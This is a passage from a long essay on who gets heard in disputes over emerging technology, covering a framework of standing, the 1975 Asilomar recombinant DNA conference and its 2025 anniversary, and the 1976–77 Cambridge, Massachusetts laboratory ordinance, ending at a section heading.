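# Who gets heard on emerging technology: outside critics of recombinant DNA, medicine, nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI

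## What standing means and who counts as an outside critic

Standing in a dispute over technology is a recognised claim to be heard, to get an answer, or to share in making the decision. Lawyers use the word more narrowly for the right to bring a lawsuit, which is better called legal standing. A practitioner is someone who builds the technology or does the research in dispute. An outside critic is a non-practitioner who objects to the technology or to how it is governed. Practitioners usually know the most about a new technology but also have the most to lose from restrictions on it, which makes it awkward for them to judge which objections deserve attention.

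Four disputes since the late 1960s show most of the ways in which societies have handled such objections.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Scientists in the field agreed on safety rules for it at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to review the issue.

Starting in the late 1960s, philosophers, theologians and lawyers joined the debates in medicine over research on human subjects, and some of them built a new profession, bioethics. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their allies taught themselves the science of drug trials and won a say in how researchers ran them.

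Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s and warned of its dangers, but he ended up outside the field that came to be called nanotechnology. Meanwhile, governments paid for panels of ordinary citizens to discuss the technology.

Solar geoengineering covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Research teams planned small balloon tests in Britain and Sweden, but outsiders objected and neither balloon flew.

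Governments and companies now face similar claims over artificial intelligence.

### A hearing, an answer, a share

Critics often have some of the three parts of standing without the others. An agency that invites written comments gives its critics a hearing, but it answers them only if it explains what it did with their objections and why. This duty is demanding because officials must have reasons they can publish, and other people can then check those reasons. Critics have a share in the decision when their agreement counts towards the result, through a vote, a seat or a veto.

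The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run consultations, publishes a scale that makes these differences easier to compare across cases. Its *Spectrum of Public Participation* (2022) has five levels, each with a promise from the organiser to the public.

| Level | What the organiser promises | What the critic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | No standing |
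| Consult | To listen, and to report how the input influenced the decision | A hearing and an answer |
| Involve | To make sure that people's concerns show up in the options, and to report back | A hearing, an answer and some influence on the options |
| Collaborate | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | A share, though the organiser may keep the last word |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | The decision itself |

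A comment period with no published response does not reach the Consult level on the IAP2 scale, whatever the organiser calls it. IAP2 treats different levels as legitimate depending on the goals, the time and money available, and how much people care about the decision, so a higher level is not always better.

IAP2 has been revising the scale. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, Inform would no longer be a level, because one-way communication gives nobody any influence. The other four would become Providing Input, Exploring Together, Designing Together and Delegating Authority. A working group submitted these proposals in late July 2026, but IAP2 had not yet adopted them when the consultant wrote, and the older names are still the familiar ones.

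The scale records what an organiser offers, so it misses critics who get their way without being offered anything. In 1998 a cotton-seed company patented a method of making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting the seed they harvested. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, recounts how a campaign group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the method "Terminator" after the film and found allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation. Monsanto, which was rumoured to be buying the patent's owner, backed down. The campaigners had power over that decision even though they had no recognised right to a say in it.

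### Outside critics and dissenting insiders

Outside critics include campaigners and affected people, such as patients or a laboratory's neighbours, who would bear the technology's risks or harms. Scholars from other disciplines, such as philosophers and lawyers, often have no personal stake and are trained in arguments about harm, fairness or rights. Theorists of the technology work out what it could become without building it, and practitioners may deny that this counts as work in the field. Religious leaders speak for their congregations, and elected politicians speak for their constituents and can also pass laws.

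Dissenting insiders, meaning practitioners or scientists in the same field who side publicly with the critics, need a category of their own. The easiest way to dismiss an outsider is to say that she does not understand the work, but this doesn't work against someone who does it. Insiders also know which records to ask for. Their dissent also shows the public that experts disagree. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the public mostly meets science after the specialists have stopped arguing. When people see a dispute early, they watch experts contradict each other and change their minds, which makes it much harder to maintain that only specialists should speak.

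An insider can still be wrong. Collins and Evans mention Martin Fleischmann, a co-founder of cold fusion research, who was fully qualified in the subject and kept believing in it after other scientists had given it up. They also argue that a scientist who comments on a specialism other than her own has no more technical authority than any other citizen, so a famous physicist who attacks genetic engineering is an outside critic.

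### Four grounds for a claim

People who ask for standing usually appeal to something they know, a risk they would run, their right to refuse, or other people they speak for, and each ground supports a different remedy.

Critics with relevant knowledge are entitled to take part when people weigh the evidence and to get a reply on the merits, but their knowledge does not entitle them to a vote. If a critic finds a flaw in a design, the engineers should fix it, even if she lives on another continent.

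Exposure to risk can give people standing even if they have no expertise, since a person who knows no chemistry can still be harmed by the air they breathe. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) includes among its core values the belief that people affected by a decision have a right to be involved in it. The remedies best suited to people exposed to a risk are warning, protection, monitoring, compensation, and an explanation of why they should bear it.

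Consent supports the strongest remedy, which is refusal. It works well in a clinic, where each patient can accept or decline a trial separately. But nobody can opt out of shared risks to the local air or the global climate, and giving everyone a veto would let any one person stop everything. Consent to a shared risk therefore tends to become a collective decision, made by ballot or through elected bodies, and the people who lose the vote still bear the risk.

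A claim to represent others can justify giving someone a part in a decision, depending on how she came to speak for them and whether they can replace her. A city councillor qualifies on both counts because voters elect her and can remove her. A campaigner may have many supporters and qualify on neither, which weakens her claim to take part in the decision but not her claim to be heard.

Many disputes over participation arise because the remedy doesn't match the critics' grounds for being heard. For example, officials who send a scientist to brief a worried town are responding to a claim about knowledge, but the residents may have wanted to know who gave permission.

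### Boundary work

People who claim standing on the basis of knowledge meet resistance in the form of boundary work, which means efforts to define who and what counts as real science, and so who may speak for it. Gieryn (1983) named the practice in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* and argued that scientists do it by picking out features of science that set it apart from whichever rival they face. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed hard, useful facts when the rival was the Church, and pure theory when the rivals were engineers.

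Gieryn identified three occasions for boundary work. A profession may want to expand into territory that others claim, shut out competitors with labels such as "amateur" or "pseudo", or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. His example of the third is a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel on whether open research was helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university science from technology when it argued against government controls, but blurred the distinction when it reminded legislators how much technology owes to science.

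The clearest case of shutting out a competitor comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, where phrenologists claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. Anatomists held that only trained people could judge such claims. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, told his audiences to look at nature and decide for themselves. But the university refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenology section.

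Phrenology was also wrong. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, governs sexual activity and is larger in men. He found it larger in women, and Combe retreated to calling his science "estimative". So boundary work against a critic shows only that scientists used a test other than the evidence, perhaps alongside it, and not that the critic had a case. Also relevant to later disputes is that a field can accept an outsider's ideas while still excluding him, as scientists did when they eventually absorbed some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology but kept Combe out.

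### Who can judge a technical question

If credentials are an unreliable test of who knows something, experience may be a better one. Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a technical field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with practitioners without doing it. They drew the distinction from their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who spends years among physicists can learn to discuss their experiments well and still be unable to run one.

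Their main example comes from Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on that land, and they had farmed for decades beside the Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans credit them with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Only one side needed interactional expertise to combine the two bodies of knowledge, and the scientists could have acquired it. Since they did not, the farmers might have done better with a go-between who spoke the scientists' language, such as a Greenpeace scientist.

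Collins and Evans thus widen the circle of experts, but they also want to limit it. Earlier scholars had shown that technical decisions should draw on more than certified scientists, but had not said how far to widen participation. Collins and Evans call this the Problem of Extension. Their solution is to let people with relevant experience, certified or not, judge the technical part of a decision, while everyone else takes part as citizens with political rights. They conceded in 2002 that the more common problem in practice was still experts who handed down judgements in secret. They later took a sharper tone, arguing in *STS as science or politics?* that the drive to democratise science had invited the scepticism about experts that now dominates American politics, though this may overstate the influence of an academic field.

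Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) and Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) both answered the 2002 paper in the journal that had published it. Wynne's *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008) restated his objection that Collins and Evans had misunderstood what the quarrel was about. He argued that people object more to the official assumption that risk is the whole issue than to being excluded from calculating the risks. Once an agency has labelled something a risk issue, anyone who reads the risk assessment and still objects looks ignorant.

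Jasanoff points out in *Technologies of Humility* that regulators long tested chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. More precise tests of single chemicals would not have fixed that mistake. She wants decision-makers to ask of any technological enterprise what it is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. Formal participation does not guarantee that these questions will be asked, because a hearing framed around risk assessment may leave no room for other kinds of objection.

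Collins and Evans are right about narrow technical questions. Whether a filter stops a particle does not depend on a vote. But someone has to choose which questions go to the experts, often before any outsider arrives. Collins and Evans would leave that choice to politics. Wynne replies that the technical and political parts are seldom so separate, and that officials present the mixture to the public as pure science. His reply is persuasive, and it makes timing important, because an outsider who enters after the question is fixed has already lost part of the argument.

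### A nurse beside a laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory announces that it will study a modified respiratory virus. A nurse who runs infection control at the nearest hospital lives across the road from the laboratory.

Her claim from knowledge is real but narrow. She knows how many isolation rooms the hospital has and that tired staff skip steps when they take off protective gear, but she cannot judge what the modification does to the virus. The laboratory's director can fairly object that she is not a virologist when the question is about the virus, but he is doing boundary work if he uses that objection to dismiss her criticism of the emergency plan. The fitting remedy is Involve, meaning that his safety staff work through the plan with her.

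Her exposure to the laboratory's risks does not depend on her job. It entitles her to prompt warning of accidents and to a written answer when she asks why the laboratory chose a residential street. Answering her question would count as Consult, while putting a leaflet through her door would count as Inform.

She has not consented either, and she can refuse only by moving house. But some of her neighbours work at the laboratory and want the project, and a veto for her would override them. The power to refuse therefore belongs to the residents together, through a ballot or the city council. This arrangement counts as Empower, even though the decision might go against her.

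If the local tenants' association elects her, she can also claim a seat on the laboratory's safety committee, which would put her at the Collaborate level. Without the election, she would sit there only as a well-informed neighbour, and the university could not fairly claim that the rest of the street had been heard. A dissenting insider could quickly strengthen her position, because a technician who reported that staff were skipping the filter checks would be much harder to dismiss.

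Now suppose she gets the seat, but the committee's remit is limited to containment. When she asks whether the experiment is worth doing at all, the chair rules the question out of order. She takes part in every decision about filters and door seals, but she has no standing on the question that brought her there.

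## Scientists set the agenda: the Asilomar conference of 1975

The molecular biologists who drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA at Asilomar had themselves raised the alarm about its risks. Their discussion was limited in a similar way, covering how to contain the experiments but leaving aside most questions about what the experiments were for.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other scientists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events in detail. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes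 of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, from 1975 to 1981, so he knew the people involved but also had his own decisions to defend.

Berg then arranged a meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973. Francis Black of Yale told them that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work or to the fame it brought. The organisers had made no effort to invite the press, and only scientists were there to speak for such people.

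### The letter and the pause

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had co-chaired the conference, suggested Berg as head of the Academy's committee, and Berg chose the other members.

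In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or to DNA from other viruses. The committee also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

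Nobody could enforce the pause, yet scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The request was narrow, which helped. Berg later told *Discover* magazine that the committee saw no harm in, for example, putting *E. coli* genes back into *E. coli*.

Even Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing method with Boyer, was reportedly turned down when he asked to join the committee. He then learned that it included no specialist in plasmids, the small rings of DNA he studied, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead.

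### The guest list

Berg took suggestions for the 1975 conference but made the final invitation list himself. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they invited people who were doing or considering the research, people the session chairs had picked, and experts on its hazards. They counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from foreign institutions and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's list and Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) put the number of journalists at 16.

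Four of the others were lawyers. Together, lawyers and journalists made up about one participant in seven. The journalists had to agree not to publish anything until the conference ended. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* points out that public interest groups took no part.

The range of scientific expertise on the list was also narrow. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the panel on plasmids which of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a molecular biologist from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, regretted the lack of ecologists. The organisers had chosen mostly experts in making the new organisms, and far fewer people who knew what such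 organisms might do in a gut or a river.

### Four days in February

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks took up most of the first three days.

On the third morning, participants received a letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, titled *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. In it, Fred Ausubel, Jonathan Beckwith and seven colleagues wrote that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had ways to take part in the decision. All nine were insiders who worked as bacterial geneticists or molecular biologists, and Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene. Berg had invited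 Beckwith, who did not come. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

That evening the participants heard much the same message from lawyers. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, had chosen the panel. He told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron, a law professor, said that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on a part in it. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, described lawsuits for negligence and for strict liability, under which people can owe damages even if they took care. He also mentioned workers' compensation and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules.

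Fredrickson, who drew on tapes of the conference and interviews with participants, thinks that this session united the scientists. They wanted to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers realised that their statement had to be definitive, and spent the night writing it. The lawyers had given the scientists a reason to agree quickly, since other people might otherwise write the rules for them. This was also a reason to keep the decision among themselves, which was the opposite of what Science for the People wanted.

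Berg had until noon the next day to get the statement approved. He preferred an informal consensus, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, forced a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and a large majority said yes. When Berg called for a show of hands on the amended statement as a whole, Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The consensus was weaker than the vote suggests. Anderson said later that he had voted in favour only because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The participants also never discussed one section of the draft, apparently on how to monitor compliance.

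NIH's new advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Ranking experiments by containment

The rules required the strength of the safeguards to match the estimated risk of the experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of safeguards.

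| Level of risk | Main safeguards | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory, such as lab coats and no eating | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine sprays | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
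| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, bacteria tested to confirm that they cannot grow elsewhere | Making a highly virulent germ resistant to a useful antibiotic |

Scientists were to defer some experiments altogether, such as those that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

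There were two kinds of safeguards. Physical containment relies on equipment, buildings and careful technique. Biological containment, which Brenner promoted at the conference, relies on bacteria, plasmids and viruses that can hardly survive outside the laboratory. One group of participants stayed up late on the second night and by morning had designed a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria.

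NIH spent the next sixteen months turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had to meet both a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, scientists had to show in laboratory tests that no more than about one in a hundred million of the transferred genes would survive in natural conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. NIH also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms for the time being.

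These rankings made practitioners hard to replace. A critic who wanted to stop an experiment had to argue that it belonged on a higher level, which required detailed knowledge of the organisms. The organisers left each investigator to decide whether special circumstances called for more protection than the scale prescribed. Practitioners also bred the weakened bacteria, and their results would determine whether the levels went up or down. Someone who thought an experiment should not be done at all, however safely, had no level to argue for. But the scale did give outsiders something they could check, since it is easier to find out whether a laboratory has an air lock than whether its staff are being careful.

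Outsiders were heard more after Asilomar than during it. NIH's advisory committee, made up almost entirely of scientists, debated three drafts of the guidelines in public meetings. NIH (1976) says that Fredrickson also consulted a second committee, with added advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and that the final rules were stricter than those agreed at Asilomar. Science for the People complained to the advisory committee that the papers NIH had sent out were incomplete and that many criticisms "have been brushed aside". Fredrickson did publish his reasons and a summary of the comments with the guidelines, so critics received some answer, but they were still commenting on a framework that practitioners had built.

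### What the agenda left out

The historian of science Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends". The organisers left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, likewise found that they explicitly excluded social risks and military uses. The programme did list "ethical and legal concerns" among its five subjects, but the lawyers who covered them talked mostly about regulation and liability.

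Scientists had made human genetic engineering a public issue. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces the debate to around 1960, when the geneticist Hermann Muller was promoting the cloning of outstanding people. Lederberg, who voted against the Asilomar statement, was another leading voice. Brandt argues that Asilomar narrowed the debate to laboratory risks. When members of the public again raised fears about human genetic engineering in the late 1970s, molecular biologists dismissed these fears as speculation, although scientists had been the first to spread them.

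The conference also lacked Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons who might have pressed the question of weapons. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Meselson's presence would have improved the discussion. Baltimore later told Grace's readers, in effect, that the omission had mattered little, since natural organisms still made more promising weapons than engineered ones. He may have been right, but the participants could not have known that in 1975.

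### The argument over Asilomar

Defenders of the conference can point out that the scientists stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt, kept to the pause without a law, and agreed on rules seven months after calling for the pause. In 2008 Berg wrote that the conference had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". The disasters that participants feared did not happen, but Fredrickson says that this should not count in their favour, because they did not know it when they had to decide.

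Most critics accept that the scientists acted responsibly but object to how few people made the decision. Sheldon Krimsky, in his history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision process and the handling of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, invited papers openly, and included environmental groups and workplace health specialists. He conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

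Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha took the criticism further in *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, responding to scientists who held up Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing. They argued that the participants reduced the problem to the risks they understood best, and that everyone else then had to defer to them. The conference did not consider the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory, because the scientists felt unable to assess it, and it ignored patents and the effects on farmers. These subjects later became central to the fight over genetically modified crops.

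The defence is stronger for the pause than for the decision to end it. Scientists who stop their own experiments impose few risks on anyone else and need nobody's permission. When they start again, their technicians and neighbours bear part of the risk, which gives those people a claim to be heard, however good the scientists' intentions. Krimsky's proposals would have partly met that claim. At the very least, inviting a few more specialists in infectious disease would have improved the decision even by the organisers' own standards, without turning the conference into a public hearing.

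The long-term effect on trust is harder to judge. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win acquiescence for a while but has ended up producing "reactive distrust". Public opposition soon followed, including hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. But Brandt's history shows that people were already uneasy about the new biology in the 1960s, so the way the scientists ran one conference can explain only part of that opposition.

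Organisers of later meetings have copied Asilomar, and AI researchers drew up principles at the same site in 2017. But according to InsideHook, Berg questioned in his 2008 essay whether such a conference could happen again. He pointed out that most of the scientists in 1975 had worked for public institutions, whereas many now had commercial interests, and that newer disputes often involved religious and ethical conflicts that a meeting could not resolve. The 1975 participants agreed in four days partly because they had similar jobs and had set aside the questions most likely to divide them.

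### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025, Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute marked the fiftieth anniversary with a meeting at the same site, called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* lists researchers, policymakers, industry experts, artists and people from civil society among the participants. An attendee writing for ISAAA AfriCenter (2025), an African biotechnology organisation, noted that Africans took part, unlike in 1975.

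The agenda was wider too. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* page lists topics including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the use of engineered organisms beyond conventional containment. Participants in a track on Indigenous biotechnologies wrote their own declaration, which Lee, Chen and Kong (2025) recorded in *A Statement of Shared Stewardship*.

The organisers still decided who could come. Inf'OGM (2025), a French watchdog on genetically modified organisms, described a closed-door event with 300 selected participants. GMWatch reported that groups working on farming, pesticides, ecology and human genetics signed a statement of protest. They wanted democratic control over biotechnology and "broad-based, open" decisions about what to regulate or prohibit (wording as republished by the Canadian website CSNN).

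The 1975 statement became interim federal policy within a day, but the 2025 meeting had a less direct route to policy. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, a workshop held immediately afterward drew on the meeting's discussions and was meant to inform recommendations that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was preparing for its member states.

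## A city council and the courts intervene on recombinant DNA

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on a recombinant DNA laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build. Under the guidelines, local communities had no part in deciding where such work should happen, but Cambridge intervened using its existing public health powers. Eight years later the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin used environmental law to stop an experiment in California that NIH had approved.

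### The dispute at Harvard

Harvard planned to convert two rooms to P3, the second-highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. The molecular biologist Mark Ptashne had proposed the laboratory, and NIH was providing $500,000 for it, according to Leber's *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), a German study of how historians recorded the dispute. City construction rules required a public meeting. That February, Harvard placed a notice among a local newspaper's classified advertisements, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). The notice announced a plan to "renovate" space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

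Harvard's own biologists objected first. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch an infection there. Her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also opposed it. When a Harvard committee reviewed the plan, worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries passed it to him. Without these dissenting scientists, the city might well have learned what the laboratory was for only after it had opened.

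Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard, the centre of the campus, into a car park. But he also had more serious reasons to take up the issue. His supporters lived mostly in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces. He suspected that his own father had died of a disease contracted at work.

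### Making it a matter of public health

The council held a second hearing on 7 July, and both hearings drew more people than the room could fit. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" Ptashne, Hubbard and NIH's Maxine Singer testified.

Mayor Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. When a Harvard biochemist offered assurances about safety, Vellucci described waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in nearby Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted he would sympathise with Vellucci's position.

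Scheffler argues that these exchanges had a lasting effect because they turned a question of national research policy into one of municipal health. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had told the *Phoenix* that it made little sense to talk about Cambridge alone, since an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. If he was right, the matter belonged to national experts. But Massachusetts law gave towns broad powers to "remove or prevent" causes of sickness, so a threat to people in Cambridge was the council's business. The city manager had earlier seen no need for the city to get involved, saying that nobody had raised a health issue about the laboratory, but he could no longer say that after the hearings.

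The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and agreed to set up a review board. Historians describe the moratorium differently. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, and Leber says it lasted six months. But the Boston members of Science for the People wrote that autumn, in the group's *Current Opinion* (1976), that it applied only to P3 and P4 experiments. Their account is probably more accurate, since they were complaining about this limit. They thought the experiments still going on at Harvard and MIT might be just as dangerous and had fewer barriers around them. They also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

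### Choosing the board

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to decide who should sit on the board. In a letter to the council dated 6 August 1976, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had turned down two designs recommended to him.

Some wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. Sullivan replied that the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so it was extremely hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He also saw a problem in scientists controlling research in which they had a personal interest. He therefore chose residents from different walks of life who belonged to neither camp and could listen to both.

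His argument against a panel of scientists was strong in this case, because Harvard's own biologists were quarrelling in public. But his board had opinions too. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, worked on policy at Tufts University and was aligned with Science for the People, according to Scheffler.

Sullivan did appoint some people with relevant expertise. Besides Krimsky, he named the city's health commissioner, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and two former city councillors, one of them also a former mayor. None of them did research, but the doctor was the kind of expert whose scarcity had bothered Ephraim Anderson at Asilomar.

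This list also explains why some sources give the board nine members and others eight. Sullivan's letter has nine names, with the health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chair and Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, as vice-chair. But the board's task was to advise the health commissioner, so the other eight appointees were citizens advising Comunale. By January 1977 Hayes was the chair, and Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, counted eight members.

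### Five months of questions

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants with his approval, ask for laboratory plans, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, and answer residents' questions. For five months, its members cross-examined experts on both sides, in what Krimsky later called a citizen court. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have stopped almost any laboratory, but the board recommended that P3 research go ahead with extra safeguards.

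The board's report reached the health commissioner on 21 December 1976 and the council on 5 January 1977. The members wrote that the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were outside their remit, so they worked within much the same limits as the scientists at Asilomar. But they rejected leaving scientists to weigh the risks and benefits among themselves. They added that, because none of them worked in the field, they had never worried about universities losing money or researchers. They called this worry the "empathy factor" and considered its absence a strength. A city might reasonably worry about losing a research programme, but scientists were already making that case.

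Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Wald said its members had done a very good job of educating themselves. This is good evidence that outsiders can learn enough in a few months to question a field's experts competently, at least when the experts are willing to teach them and to criticise one another.

*Who Decides Who Decides?*, a 1977 essay, reported a basic belief among university teachers that people outside the community of peers should not constrain inquiry. It warned that a university would probably set a precedent if it gave up its exclusive right to decide on recombinant DNA research. This objection is stronger against a ban on a subject than against rules about where and how to study it. Science for the People had warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre, and academic freedom gives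 a university no special right to decide whether its neighbours are exposed to that exhaust.

### The ordinance

The council turned the board's proposals into law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci tried to add a complete ban. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when this failed, Vellucci joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance and filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Ackermann thought a ban would be useless because scientists barred from working in their laboratories would work in their basements in Belmont, a nearby suburb.

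The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city and added further requirements.

| Subject | What Cambridge added |
|---|---|
| Weakened bacteria | Every P3 experiment had to use organisms that met at least the EK2 standard of biological containment |
| The most hazardous work | A ban on anything that NIH ranked as more hazardous than P3 with EK2 |
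| Looser federal rules | If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change |
| University safety committees | Laboratory technicians and at least one community representative, approved by the city's health board |
| Laboratory workers | A safety manual, compulsory training, checks for escaped bacteria in workers' intestines, and reports of unusual illnesses |
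| Enforcement | Site visits, fines of $200 a day, and closure of a laboratory that broke the rules |

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all this. It had at least five members, including the health commissioner.

Meselson's one reservation was about the EK2 requirement. He thought P3 combined with EK2 would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some experiments down from P4 to P3, and that the extra precaution would give researchers little trouble. The board had borrowed the idea from a University of Michigan study. Meselson did not get the change he wanted.

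Leber thinks that historians have made too much of the episode. The ordinance mostly followed the NIH guidelines, and Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments, because NIH had relaxed its rules by the time the laboratory was ready. Leber adds that some of the best-known accounts came from people involved in the dispute, including Krimsky. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had also tried to regulate the work before Cambridge did. These corrections are fair, but the ordinance still gave the city the power to inspect and close laboratories, which NIH had never offered it.

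### Delay and the gap in federal rules

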